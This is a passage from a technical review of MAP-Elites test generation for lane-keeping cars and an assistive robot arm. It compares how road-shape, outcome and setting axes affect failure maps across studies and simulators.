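The axis on Zohdinasab's maps runs from 145 to 199, which suggests that it measures average clearance from the lane edge. High values would then mean that the car stayed close to the centre, and low values that it spent much of the drive away from it. If the numbers were distances from the lane centre, even the best-centred drive would have averaged almost three quarters of the offset of the worst one, which is hard to believe of a car that completes plenty of roads safely. As clearances in centimetres, the values would suit a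 lane about four metres wide.

The axis therefore most likely records clearance from the edge, which would make the description of the maps right and the definition reversed. This is an inference from the numbers, because the thesis repeats the original definition without correcting it.

### When an axis resembles the score

On this reading, the score is the smallest clearance during the drive and lateral position is the average clearance, so both are calculated from the same list of positions. A car with a low average has spent a long time near the edge, where a small error is enough to take it out of the lane, and leaving the lane lowers the average further. A high-failure region at the low end of this axis is therefore partly a result of how the two measures are defined.

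The overlap is not complete, because a car that fails can have a much higher average clearance than one that survives. Suppose the lane is four metres wide, so a centred car has two metres of clearance. One car drives half a metre off centre all the way and survives, with an average clearance of 1.5 metres. Another stays centred for nine tenths of the road, then slides over the edge in the last tenth, where its clearance averages 0.95 metres. Its average for the whole road is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 1.895 metres.

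Lateral position can thus separate a car that drives badly throughout from one that makes a single sudden mistake, and these failures might well have different causes. The failure maps are less helpful, because they show that the car tends to leave its lane when it is already close to the edge but do not explain how it got there.

Steering variation overlaps less with the score, so it would be a fairer test of outcome axes, but the evidence for it is weak. Pairing it with turn count produced the fewest failures of any pair, and Zohdinasab found that drives with the same steering variation may or may not fail, depending on lateral position.

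The overlap may help the search, however. MAP-Elites tries to fill every interval of its axes, and the low intervals of this axis contain drives with very little clearance. The grid therefore pushes the search towards near misses, and a small change to a near miss may produce a failure. On a grid of road shapes, only the competition inside each cell pushes that way. This could explain why the three pairs with lateral position have the highest totals. If so, it would justify using the score a second time, as an axis, but it wouldn't justify preferring outcome axes in general.

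A tester who wants to keep lateral position as an axis could average it only over the stretch before the car gets into difficulty, for example the first half of the road. A high-failure region on that axis would then predict failure, because the average would no longer include the drive's worst moment. Neither the original study nor the thesis tried this.

### The follow-up with a different choice of parents

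DeepHyperion-CS, the tool in Zohdinasab's thesis, changes how MAP-Elites chooses which elite to mutate. Each elite has a contribution score, which is the number of times its mutants entered the archive divided by the number of times the search picked it. An elite picked ten times with three successful mutants scores 0.3. New elites start at 1, so they have an early chance of being picked. In half the iterations the search favours elites with a high score, and in the other half it picks one at random as before.

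This preference worked better than the similar one that Calamita and colleagues tried. On the lane-keeping car, DeepHyperion-CS found significantly more failing cells than the original tool for both feature pairs that included lateral position. The two tools were about equal for the pair that combined steering variation with road curvature (which replaced the radius of the sharpest bend).

The thesis does not establish whether road or behaviour axes are better, because it does not test a pair made up only of road axes. Driving simulations were too computationally intensive to test every combination, so Zohdinasab chose one pair of behaviour axes and two mixed pairs. Of these, the mixed pair of turn count and lateral position had the most failing cells, averaging over 20. In 2021, the pair of behaviour axes had by far the most.

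The size of the change is more striking than the order. The behaviour pair had 53.4 failing cells in the earlier study. In the thesis it had about 15, not counting cells that already failed in the training data, despite the better choice of parents. The thesis also started the search from 48 roads instead of 24, measured the ten hours in simulated time, and added another tool to the comparison. The added tool may matter more than it seems to, because the range of each axis came from the results of all the tools together. A few extreme drives by one tool can stretch an axis, which widens every interval and merges cells that used to be separate. Counts of failing cells can therefore be compared within one set of maps, but not between studies.

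Zohdinasab also changed the scoring by setting a minimum score of −0.1, so a car far outside its lane scores no worse than one just over the line. This stops the search from pursuing ever more extreme versions of a known failure. As with the invented car, all failures then tie, and the first one placed in a cell stays there.

### How much the archive helped

In the original study, DeepHyperion appeared to find far more failures than its rival DeepJanus, which searches for pairs of similar roads where the car handles one and fails on the other. DeepJanus reported only 5.2 failures per run, while DeepHyperion reported almost 140 with its weakest pair of features.

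Much of this gap may come from which roads the tools report. DeepJanus returns only a small selection of the roads it tries, so Zohdinasab counted its failures both in that selection and in all the roads it generated. With all the roads included, DeepJanus matched DeepHyperion-CS in failing cells on two of the three pairs. DeepHyperion-CS was clearly ahead only on turn count and lateral position.

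This comparison is much fairer, and the archive has a modest advantage on one grid. Neither experiment on the car included plain random roads, so neither shows how much of the archive's success came from its elites and how much from testing many roads.

### What the training data suggest about causes

Neither study traced the car's failures to their causes. Zohdinasab's comparison of the failing cells with the network's training data comes closest to evidence of them. The table gives the average number of new failing cells per run, split by whether the training data already covered the cell.

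| Axes | New failing cells outside the training data | New failing cells with safe training data |
|---|---|---|
| Steering variation and lateral position | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Turn count and lateral position | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Steering variation and curvature | 12.1 | 0.0 |

On the last grid, every new failing cell lay in a region that the training data did not cover. These failures may all have the same cause, too little training on such drives. If so, the archive spreads a single fault over about 12 cells, and one round of extra training might fix them all.

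On the grid of turn count and lateral position, nearly half of the new failing cells already contained safe training drives. Safe and failing drives can therefore have the same coordinates, so the difference between them must come from something the two axes don't measure.

Outcome axes are harder to read this way because the autopilot drove the training roads, and it presumably steers more smoothly than a network that imitates it. A cell with high steering variation may be missing from the training data because the autopilot never drives like that, even on the same road. The gap would then be another sign that the network drives badly, and adding more of the autopilot's smooth drives would not fill it.

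A tester could distinguish these possibilities by retraining the network on roads from one failing cell and checking whether the failures in the other cells disappear, much as *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* did with clusters of images. The thesis does something similar with another tool, DeepAtash-LR, which generates failures in a chosen cell and uses them to retrain the driving network. That retraining was meant to improve the car in the chosen cell without making it worse elsewhere, not to find out which other cells share the fault.

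### Letting a program find the input features

DeepHyperion needs people to describe hundreds of roads and then find formulas for what they saw. *TopoMap* (2025) automates this work. It compresses each input into a shorter list of numbers and groups similar lists into clusters. Both steps can be done in many ways, so it tries several combinations. For each one, it trains a separate neural network to predict an input's cluster from the original input, and finds the pair of clusters that the network confuses most easily. It keeps the combination for which that pair is easiest to distinguish.

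The clusters depend only on the inputs, not on the system under test. They serve as axes, although none has a name or a scale. When people sorted digit images into these clusters, they often said they had judged by how bold the digit was (65%) or which way it leaned (58%). DeepHyperion's raters had identified the same two qualities by hand.

*TopoMap* is useful here because it includes a test with known faults. The team deliberately damaged the training of neural networks, for example by mislabelling some images or changing the learning rate. They then looked for the smallest group of clusters on which each damaged network did significantly worse than the healthy one.

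*TopoMap* could compare its groups with DeepHyperion's only on handwritten digits, because a driving scenario in DeepHyperion is a road, which the simulator turns into camera images, whereas *TopoMap* groups the images that go directly into the network. The two methods grouped the digits quite differently, with a similarity of 0.605, where 1 means identical groups. In the groups that exposed a fault, the network did worse under the fault on 96% of the images with *TopoMap* and 88% with DeepHyperion. For faults too slight to show up on the full test set, the figures were 89% and 77%.

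As shares of a 10,000-image test set, these groups come to only about three images for *TopoMap* and four or five for DeepHyperion in the first case, and about five for each in the second. The comparison therefore covers only the purest parts of each map. Across the whole maps, each method was better at separating misread digits from the rest on three of the six classifiers.

The experiment also shows that knowing which region fails may be of little help in identifying the fault. The same digit cluster appeared in 68% of the groups that exposed a fault, although the faults were of many kinds. The team considers this a strength, because a tester who starts with that cluster will find most faults quickly. But it also makes causes harder to tell apart, since accuracy on hard-to-read digits will drop whatever has gone wrong in training.

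*TopoMap* has no lane-keeping car, and its closest equivalent is a set of single camera frames, each with the correct steering angle. The learned regions were much less useful here. Exposing a fault took 30% of the test frames on average, and the same number of frames chosen at random exposed it 88% of the time. In the selected regions, 22% of the frames did worse under the fault, compared with 17% in the random selections. The team noted elsewhere that these heavily compressed frames show mostly road and differ only subtly. A single frame also lacks much of what DeepHyperion's axes record, such as how many turns the road has or how the car steered earlier.

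## Road-shape maps compared across simulators

Two later studies of lane-keeping cars adopted the maps of Zohdinasab and colleagues but kept only road axes: the number of turns and the curvature of the sharpest bend. Both studies examined whether a failure in one simulator would also happen in another. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) presented Digital Siblings, which searches in two simulators separately and then merges the maps. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) presented MultiSim, which runs every road in two simulators during the search.

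### Why road cells can be compared

Curvature is one divided by the bend's radius, so 0.24 means a radius of about four metres. A road with three turns and a sharpest curvature of 0.24 keeps its cell when the simulator or the driving software changes, but its outcome cell can change. If the car's steering variation on one road is 0.1 in one simulator and 0.2 in the other, the road falls in a different cell on each map, and a tester who compares the 0.1 cells of the two maps is comparing different roads. Such a difference is realistic, since Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in one of their simulators could not steer as sharply as in the other two.

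This also matters for comparing versions of the driving software. If engineers retrain the network and rerun the stored roads, a failing cell that turns safe on a road grid means that the new network handles those roads. On a grid of steering variation, a failing cell may empty because the failures have stopped or because the car now fails with smoother steering, which moves the failures to a neighbouring cell. The tester could still compare results road by road, but the grid would no longer help.

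Road cells are comparable only if the maps use the same interval boundaries and contain the same roads. Two separate searches usually leave different roads in a cell, so a difference in results could come from the roads rather than the simulators. Digital Siblings therefore sets common boundaries and runs every road in both simulators.

Biagiola and colleagues also justify using road axes by saying that road properties identify "unique failure scenarios". That claim needs to be examined separately, because a cell that can be compared across simulators may still contain failures with several causes.

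### How Digital Siblings merges two maps

A company can build a digital twin, a simulation that closely copies its own vehicle, but this is expensive and can take up to five years. Many testers use general-purpose simulators instead. Biagiola and colleagues wanted to know whether two such simulators together would predict failures on a twin better than either alone.

The team chose BeamNG, which models the vehicle as a flexible network of masses and springs, and Udacity, which treats it as a rigid body. Their reference was a third simulator that replicates the Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric car. They did not drive the physical car on the test roads, but relied on earlier work in which the steering angles of the real car and its replica were statistically indistinguishable. This supports using the replica in place of the real car, but does not show that both fail on the same roads.

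The systems under test were three neural networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each had one version for plain simulator images and another for images that a separate network had made to look like photographs. The method has four steps:

1. Run the MAP-Elites search five times in each simulator and pool the elites, so that a cell can hold several roads.
2. Run the roads from each simulator in the other one. Both maps then contain the same roads in the same cells.
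3. For each simulator, calculate the share of roads in a cell on which the car left its lane.
4. Multiply the two shares to get the merged value of the cell.

Multiplying the two simulators' failure rates gives a high value only where the car fails often in both. In the cell for three turns and a curvature of 0.25, DAVE-2 never failed in BeamNG but did fail in Udacity, so the product was zero. The car was also safe on the twin. In the cell for one turn and a curvature of 0.23, DAVE-2 failed on every road in both simulators, so the product was 1. On the twin, it failed on half of those roads.

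In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two errors that a simulator can cause. False alarms are failures that do not recur in reality, and false confidence comes from missing real failures. Multiplying the shares reduces false alarms but increases false confidence.

The product also doesn't show whether the car fails on the same roads in both simulators. Suppose a cell contains four roads. If the car fails on roads 1 and 2 in BeamNG and on roads 3 and 4 in Udacity, the simulators give opposite results on every road, but the merged value is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it fails on roads 1 and 2 in both, the results match on every road and the merged value is still 0.25. The fraction of roads on which the car fails in both simulators would be 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. This fraction can be calculated because both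 maps contain the same roads.

### How well the merged map predicted failures

Biagiola and colleagues compared each of the other maps with the twin's map cell by cell. They counted a twin cell as failing if the car failed on any road in it, then used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each map ranked failing cells above safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of failing cells, roughly 0.1 to 0.2 here.

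| Network and images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Merged map |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, plain | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| DAVE-2, photo-like | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, photo-like | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, photo-like | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The merged map scored highest in four of the six cases. It averaged 0.60, compared with 0.58 for BeamNG and 0.50 for Udacity, so merging improved very little on the better simulator. The stronger reason to merge is that a tester without a twin cannot know which simulator is better, and the merged map avoids the risk of picking the worse one.

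The merged map's correlation with the twin's map ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 for plain images and from 0.42 to 0.46 for photo-like ones. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about half of the variation between the twin's cells (0.71² = 0.50).

The team also tried a different outcome for the same road cells, storing the car's largest distance from the lane centre, averaged over the roads in each cell. This measure also reflects near misses. The merged score for Chauffeur on plain images rose from 0.742 to 0.940, but the change helped in three of the six cases and hurt in the other three. Still, it shows that a tester can keep road axes for comparison and also record how the car drove.

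### A distinctive road and a distinct cause

Biagiola and colleagues define unique failure scenarios as failures "with distinctive road properties". By that definition, every failing cell on a road-shape map contains a unique scenario, regardless of why the car failed. They also use the maps to avoid reporting the same failure repeatedly, but the definition is too weak for that because failures in different cells can have the same cause.

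Adding a gentle second bend to a one-turn road moves the road to another cell even if the car still fails at the same sharp bend, so one fault can count as two unique scenarios.

The axes can also put different failures in the same cell, because they ignore the order, spacing and direction of the bends. Sorokin and colleagues found that in BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane when a road segment was shorter than 15 metres and the next one turned left. Neither segment length nor turn direction is an axis, so these failures can share a cell with those where the car runs wide at the sharpest bend.

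### Searching for failures that simulators share

MultiSim describes a road by ten numbers, the angles and lengths of five segments. Its genetic search combines and mutates roads, and scores each one on four goals:

- a large departure from the lane centre in one simulator,
- a large departure in the other,
- a small difference between the two, and
- a large distance from roads that the search has already stored.

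The stored roads form a list without cells. The grid comes in only after the search, when the testers place all roads in cells by number of turns and curvature. The curvature axis has a granularity of 0.02, and the cell labelled 0.24 takes roads within 0.02 of that value. An example map holds 412 roads in 48 cells, 13 of which contain a failure. From each failing cell the testers pick three failing roads at random and run them five times in a third simulator. A failure counts as valid only if it recurs every time. (A deterministic simulator would need only one run.)

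The grid therefore spreads the checking effort over different roads but does not guide the search. Three random picks from a cell can also miss a rare failure mechanism. If one in ten of the cell's failing roads fails for a different reason, all three picks miss those roads about 73% of the time (0.9³). Sorokin and colleagues tried five picks and saw no significant change in their results, but they measured how many failures recurred, not how many different causes the failures had.

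The team tested three driving networks: DAVE-2, an image transformer called ViT, and TCP, which also uses planned waypoints. They ran them in the BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey simulators, now treating Donkey as equal to the other two instead of as a reference. On average, 70% of the checked MultiSim failures were valid, compared with 65% for Digital Siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator.

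The comparison with single simulators is biased towards MultiSim, because a MultiSim failure had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, while a failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two new ones. The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, and for DAVE-2, searching in Udacity alone found the most, with the best MultiSim pair close behind. The result for Digital Siblings is not evidence about MAP-Elites, because the team replaced that search with MultiSim's own genetic search.

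The best pair of simulators depended on the network. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but about a quarter for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for TCP and 55% for DAVE-2. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that one pair differs mainly in vehicle physics and the other in how the road looks, so each exposes different weaknesses. If they are right, the choice of simulators affects which failures pass the check.

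Road settings did help the search in another way. The team trained a surrogate model to predict from a road's parameters whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree, and skipped roads where the predicted probability of disagreement was above 0.7. The average number of valid failures per run rose from 4.1 to 8.3 for TCP but barely changed for the other two networks. On the DAVE-2 map, the predicted disagreements lay between the failing and the safe cells, where a small difference in physics or rendering could plausibly change the result.

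### Two failures on one road

Sorokin and colleagues give one example of a 70-metre road with a sharp right bend, a sharp left bend and a gentle right bend. They place it in the cell for three turns and a curvature of 0.24. The car left its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity. With BeamNG and Udacity as the siblings, the product for this road alone would be 1 × 0 = 0, so Digital Siblings would have wrongly predicted a safe drive on Donkey.

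The failures in BeamNG and Donkey share a cell and a label, but they may have different causes. Sorokin and colleagues did not diagnose them, so the following causes are invented. Suppose that in BeamNG the network responds to the next segment too early and steers into the left lane, while in Donkey it steers correctly but the car enters the bend too fast and slides wide. Training on more roads with short segments would then repair only the BeamNG failure, and slowing down before sharp bends would repair only the Donkey failure.

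These failures would have different causes, yet both maps would show a failing cell in the same position, and multiplying the values would give the strongest possible sign of agreement. MultiSim would make the same mistake, since Sorokin and colleagues assume that a failure in all three simulators indicates a true defect in the driving network. Agreement does make it less likely that a quirk of one simulator caused the failure. But it only concerns whether the car failed, and a road that is hard in several ways can make the car fail differently in each simulator.

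Recording where and on which side the car left the lane would distinguish the two invented failures. A tester could store this with each road without changing the road axes, so the maps would remain comparable across simulators.

### Looking for causes after the search

Sorokin and colleagues do not study root causes, but they suggest looking for them afterwards by applying decision trees or decision rules to the roads and recorded drives. A rule might be that the car leaves its lane when a segment is shorter than 15 metres and the next one turns left. Such a rule can use all ten road parameters, so it can separate failures that the two-axis grid puts in one cell. It can also group failures from different cells that meet the same condition.

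*Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023), for example, learned readable rules for test inputs that cause spurious failures, which come from invalid or unrealistic inputs. Its best approach produced models with an average accuracy of 83% on cyber-physical systems and networks. However, this accuracy measures how well the models predict failure, and two mechanisms that act on the same kind of road would produce a single rule. Data from the drives or retraining could help separate the two mechanisms.

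In *SimFusion*, more recent work from the same group, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) judged the variety of failures by their outcomes, clustering them by measurements such as the smallest distance to another road user and the hardest braking. They compared fast, simple simulators with slower, detailed ones, and confirmed reported failures in the detailed ones. Measuring all outcomes in one reference simulator makes their values comparable again, at least for a fixed version of the driving software.

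The results also show why overall agreement between simulators is a poor guide to agreement about failures. The simple and detailed simulators produced the same result in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other. Nearly all of these matching results were safe drives, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

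## A shared-control robot arm indexed by object spacing and user noise

Biagiola and colleagues chose road axes to compare simulators, whereas Fontaine and Nikolaidis used setting axes to find out how difficult conditions can become before a robot arm stops helping its user. They posted a preprint in 2020, and the conference version is Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2021).

### The arm, the bottles and the simulated user

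Steering a six-jointed arm to a bottle with a joystick is hard, so the robot tries to work out which bottle the user wants and moves towards it on its own. The system under test is hindsight optimization, a widely used program for this task. It keeps a probability for each bottle, updates it from the joystick commands, and moves the arm in a weighted average of the directions to the bottles. It assumes users steer roughly straight towards their goal. Its designers had tested it with people reaching for one of three objects in a row facing the robot.

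Fontaine and Nikolaidis let the search place the bottles anywhere in a rectangle of 25 by 20 centimetres. Each bottle has two coordinates, and five more numbers describe the user's mistakes. The simulated user follows a straight line of waypoints from the robot's hand to the chosen bottle, and each number shifts one of the five intermediate waypoints sideways by up to 5 centimetres. A scenario has nine parameters with two bottles and eleven with three.

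The user always pushes towards the next waypoint, harder when it is far away and more gently when it is close. This imitates people in the pilot studies, who tended to push hard to correct the robot and then ease off.

The score is the time the robot takes to reach the right bottle. The simulator stops each run after 10 seconds, so a score of 10 means failure.

### Which axes need a run

The study used four axes in various combinations.

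| Axis | What it measures | Intervals | Computable before the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing | distance from the user's bottle to the nearest other one | 25 | yes |
| User noise | square root of the sum of the five squared shifts | 100 | yes |
| Rationality | how directly the user steers from wherever the arm is | 101 | no |
| Collision | whether the arm hits an obstacle | 2 | no |

Computing the two setting axes takes only simple arithmetic. If one bottle stands 6 centimetres to the side of the other and 8 centimetres behind it, the spacing is √(36 + 64) = 10 centimetres. Shifts of 3, 0, −4, 0 and 0 centimetres give a user noise of √(9 + 16) = 5 centimetres. Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues (2023) used both axes again in *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* and confirmed that neither depends on the robot's policy.

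The user's rationality is measured by β. Each possible command has a total *C*, which is the length of the move plus the distance that would then remain to the bottle, in metres. The model assumes that a user chooses a command with a probability proportional to e^(−β*C*). A user with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always moves straight towards the bottle. If the bottle is 20 centimetres ahead, a 2-centimetre move straight towards it gives *C* = 0.200, and a sideways move of the same length gives 0.221. The straight move is only about 1.2 times as likely as the sideways one at β = 10, but about 8 times as likely at β = 100.

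After the run, the tester estimates the user's rationality by finding the β between 0 and 1,000 that best explains their commands at the start and at the five waypoints. Rationality describes the user, but it is an outcome axis because the calculation needs the arm's actual position at each of those points.

### Settings as operating limits

A grid of object spacing and user noise can show directly how much noise and how little spacing the robot can tolerate. If failures stop beyond a certain spacing, that spacing is an operating limit, and somebody can apply it by moving the bottles apart. A grid of observed behaviour, such as how long the arm hesitated, would not show how far apart to place them.

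The rule for keeping elites also suits this purpose. Each cell keeps the slowest run found in it, so if that run is quick, it is evidence that the robot copes with every arrangement in the cell. A time-out shows only that at least one arrangement fails, and such arrangements may be rare. Zohdinasab and colleagues' maps of the share of failing drives would better show what usually happens.

### Why evenly sampled scenarios bunch together

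Sampling every parameter evenly does not fill the grid evenly. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this *behaviour space distortion*, and it affects axes based on scenario settings as well as those based on outcomes.

Suppose two bottles are placed at random in five places along a line and, for simplicity, can share a place. There are 25 equally likely arrangements. The bottles are one place apart in eight of them and two places apart in six, but four places apart in only two, because that requires one bottle at each end. More than half of the arrangements therefore put the bottles one or two places apart, on either side of the mean distance of 1.6.

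The effect grows as an axis combines more parameters. Nikolaidis gives the example of the mean distance between many objects, which almost always comes out close to its expected value. User noise combines five shifts, and a low value requires all of them to be small at once. For noise *r* of up to 5 centimetres, the share of random users with less noise than *r* is the volume of a five-dimensional ball divided by the volume of a five-dimensional cube:

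5.26 × *r*⁵ / 10⁵, with *r* in centimetres.

The axis runs to about 11.2 centimetres, and about two thirds of random users fall between 5 and 7.6 centimetres. Only about 9 random scenarios in 100,000 fall in the lowest tenth of the axis, or roughly one in a run of 10,000. Yet this tenth contains 250 of the grid's 2,500 cells, including all those for a nearly perfect user.

A tester can avoid this problem when the axes are scenario settings, because the cell can be worked out without a simulation. For example, the tester can choose the spacing and noise first, then place the second bottle at that distance and scale a random set of shifts to that noise, redrawing any that break the limits. Ten thousand runs would then allow four attempts per cell. This method doesn't work for rationality, which can't be worked out without a simulation.

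### Three searches on three grids

Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared MAP-Elites with two other searches. Random search drew every parameter uniformly from its range. CMA-ES, a standard optimiser, samples scenarios from a probability distribution and repeatedly shifts and reshapes that distribution towards higher scores. Neither uses an archive, so the researchers sorted the scenarios from both into cells afterwards. Each search had 10,000 runs per trial and five trials per grid.

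The last column below divides the QD-score by the number of filled cells. It gives the approximate time, in seconds, that the robot needed in an average elite.

| Grid | Search | Coverage | QD-score | Time per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing and noise, two bottles | Random | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 |
| | CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 |
| | MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 |
| Spacing and noise, three bottles | Random | 41.9% | 7,586 | 7.2 |
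| | CMA-ES | 34.5% | 7,265 | 8.4 |
| | MAP-Elites | 57.4% | 11,204 | 7.8 |
| Spacing and rationality, two bottles | Random | 22.3% | 3,464 | 6.2 |
| | CMA-ES | 24.8% | 4,540 | 7.3 |
| | MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 10,128 | 6.4 |

MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and QD-score on every grid, and all these differences were significant (p < 0.001). CMA-ES found the slowest runs on average but covered a smaller part of the grid. The QD-score is not a count of failures, however, because two successful 5-second runs add as much to it as one time-out.

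The two grids with two bottles almost directly compare a setting axis with an outcome axis. Replacing user noise with rationality hardly changed MAP-Elites' coverage, but it cut random search's coverage by more than half. A single badly shifted waypoint is enough to make low rationality likely, so randomly sampled users cluster on one side of that grid. MAP-Elites can move beyond that side by making small changes to the most rational users it has found. The archive therefore helped most on the axis where the tester could not choose the cell in advance. However, this gain came from the severe clustering, and an outcome axis without it might show no such gain.

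MAP-Elites' advantage over random search on spacing and noise is less impressive than it looks. A tester could have covered the grid by choosing the cells directly, without building on earlier scenarios, so the benefit of MAP-Elites there is a harder scenario in each cell. Its lead in QD-score also fell from 44% in the original study to 22% (11,758 against 9,647) when Bhatt and colleagues repeated the comparison on a grid of the same size.

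Their own search, which used a surrogate model, reached 21,400. Each cell can contribute at most 10, so the search must have filled at least 2,140 of the 2,500 cells. MAP-Elites filled about 1,575 in the original study, so many of the cells it left empty must have been reachable.

### The limits that emerged

On the original maps, the robot worked efficiently when the bottles were far apart and the user was nearly perfect. It failed in many cells with noisy users, as the researchers had expected. But it also failed in some cells where the user's noise was almost zero, so no level of user skill guarantees success for every arrangement of the bottles.

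The safe region appeared safe partly because of the search method. Bhatt and colleagues found failures with widely spaced bottles and a nearly perfect user, where MAP-Elites had found none. They explain that a low-scoring search leaves designers without information about some scenarios. Nikolaidis, describing a map from the improved methods in 2024, still reports a spacing above which the robot never timed out, however noisy the user. Both findings can hold if that spacing is wider than in any of the newly discovered failures.

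Any operating limit read from an archive may prove too lenient. While the robot's program stays the same, further searching can add failures to a region but cannot remove any, so revisions can only make the limit stricter. A household that wants to rely on a minimum spacing should add a margin to it, or have testers search the cells just above it much more thoroughly than the rest.

### From a stuck arm to a cost function

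To find out why the robot failed, Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed elites from different parts of the maps. In two of the replays, the arm got stuck at the wrong bottle, once with a very noisy user and once with a nearly perfect one. When they replayed the noisy user's scene with perfect steering, the robot reached the right bottle.

The failure with the nearly perfect user surprised the researchers. The bottles stood in a column from the robot's viewpoint, and the arm stopped at the front one on its way to the back one. The original test with people could not have exposed this failure because its objects stood in a row.

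The arm stayed stuck even though the simulated user kept steering towards the right bottle. By reading the program's code, the researchers found that two things combined to cause this:

1. *The cost function made the robot overconfident.* The program charges a cost for each moment the arm has not reached a bottle. Far from the bottle this charge is constant. Within a fixed distance of it, the charge is smaller and falls steadily as the arm approaches. Near the wrong bottle, that bottle therefore looks much cheaper than the others, and almost all of the probability shifts to it.
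2. *The user pushed too gently.* The robot adds its own command to the user's. The simulated user eases off near a waypoint, so the robot's pull towards the wrong bottle can cancel the user's push.

They then tried changing each part. Removing the falling cost near the bottles let the robot reach the right one in both scenarios. Applying the maximum joystick input also freed the arm, so a real user could always reach the right bottle eventually, but only by working against the robot. Some of these failures are therefore better described as long delays that demand effort from the user.

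The repair has a drawback, because the falling cost helps users line up the hand with a bottle once they are close. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest keeping the falling cost but starting it at a distance proportional to the spacing of the bottles. They also suggest penalising excessive confidence, or allowing for users who change goals. Nikolaidis later reported that the group had used these failures to refine the cost function and prevent them.

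### Whether the grid separated the two failures

The two failures fell in different cells along the noise axis, so both stayed in the archive. A search for the single worst case might have found only failures with noisy users.

But the axes did not capture what was special about the failure with the nearly perfect user, which was that the bottles stood in a column. Spacing measures how far apart the bottles are, not the direction in which they are lined up. At the same level of user noise, bottles 10 centimetres apart in a row therefore share a cell with bottles 10 centimetres apart in a column. Seeing the column required replaying the run, and understanding why it mattered required reading the code.

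The map also cannot show how far each kind of failure extends. With moderate noise and closely spaced bottles, the arm might get stuck because of the column or because of the user's steering. Both failures would score 10, so the archive would keep whichever came first and discard the other. A third setting axis, the angle between the line through the bottles and the robot's line of approach, would separate these scenarios. The tester could compute this angle before the run, but would first have to suspect that direction matters.

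Separating the two failures was a mistake anyway by the repair test, since a single change to the cost function fixed both. An outcome axis might have grouped them correctly. In a later task, where a person labels packages while the robot stamps them, Bhatt and colleagues used such an axis, the highest probability that the robot gave to a wrong goal. They chose it because the earlier work had exposed failures of inference and they wanted to find other kinds as well. In one elite, this probability was only 0.3. The robot had judged the person's goal correctly but lost time because its straight path took it close to its joint limits and it had to replan.

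On the bottle task, both stuck arms would presumably have scored high on that axis, and an archive with only that axis could have kept just one of them. If it had kept the case with the noisy user, engineers might have found the right repair but never learned that the robot could fail a skilled user. The best axis therefore depends on whether testers want to know when the robot fails or how many faults it has.

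### A collision axis for comparing two programs

In a second experiment, Fontaine and Nikolaidis compared hindsight optimization with policy blending, which mixes the user's and robot's commands in fixed proportions when there is only one possible goal. They put an obstacle between the robot and a single bottle and ran MAP-Elites once for each program, with 20,000 scenarios and a limit of 15 seconds. They indexed the grid by the sideways distance between bottle and obstacle, the user's noise, and whether the arm hit the obstacle.

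The collision axis kept low-scoring failures in the archive. A run ended as soon as the arm hit the obstacle, so an early collision had a low score. If the archive had been indexed by settings alone, a slow but safe run with the same distance and noise could have replaced the collision.

Coverage also means something different on this grid, where low coverage is a good sign because half of the cells can fill only if the arm collides. Hindsight optimization covered 47% of the grid and left the collision half nearly empty. Its few collisions came from occasional delays in sending commands to the simulated arm, which a deterministic simulator would not have. Policy blending covered 69% of the grid. The safe half can account for at most 50 percentage points of that, so at least 19 points came from collisions, which means that at least 38% of the collision cells were full.

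Replays showed two ways the arm could hit the obstacle under policy blending. A very noisy user could steer the arm into it, or the user and the robot could choose safe routes on opposite sides of it. The blended command was 60% robot and 40% user. If the robot commands 5 centimetres per second to the left and the user commands 5 to the right, the arm moves left at 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1 centimetre per second, too slowly to get round the obstacle.

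Here the setting axes matched the mechanisms quite well. When the bottle stood far enough to one side, a nearly straight path was clear and only very noisy users caused collisions. Nearly perfect users had collisions when the bottle was more directly in the way. When the bottle was in the way and the user was also noisy, the settings did not identify the mechanism, because either one could have been responsible.

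### Repeating the failures on a real arm

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a physical arm to recreate the scenarios they had described, with a person supplying real joystick commands, and recorded the results on video. This shows that the failures can also happen outside the simulator, but not how often they would happen in use, because the person was reproducing a known failure. The researchers say that real users might not behave like their simulated one, and propose a study in which people use the arm to reach for bottles in the failing positions without being told how to steer it.

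Such a study would suit the column, since it needs only an awkward arrangement of the bottles, not unusual behaviour from the user. Failures that depend on a particular pattern of steering mistakes would be much harder to check. Bhatt and colleagues also recreated four of their scenarios on a real arm by having a person copy the simulated movements. They decided against a study with freely acting users because failures this rare would require very many participants.

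## Kitchen layouts indexed by how the work was divided

A tester can place two bottles 10 centimetres apart, but cannot directly make the robot do all the work and its human partner none, because the division of work emerges only as the two of them act. In *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) searched for kitchen layouts that lead to different divisions of work, and indexed their archives only by outcomes.

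### The kitchen and its two cooks

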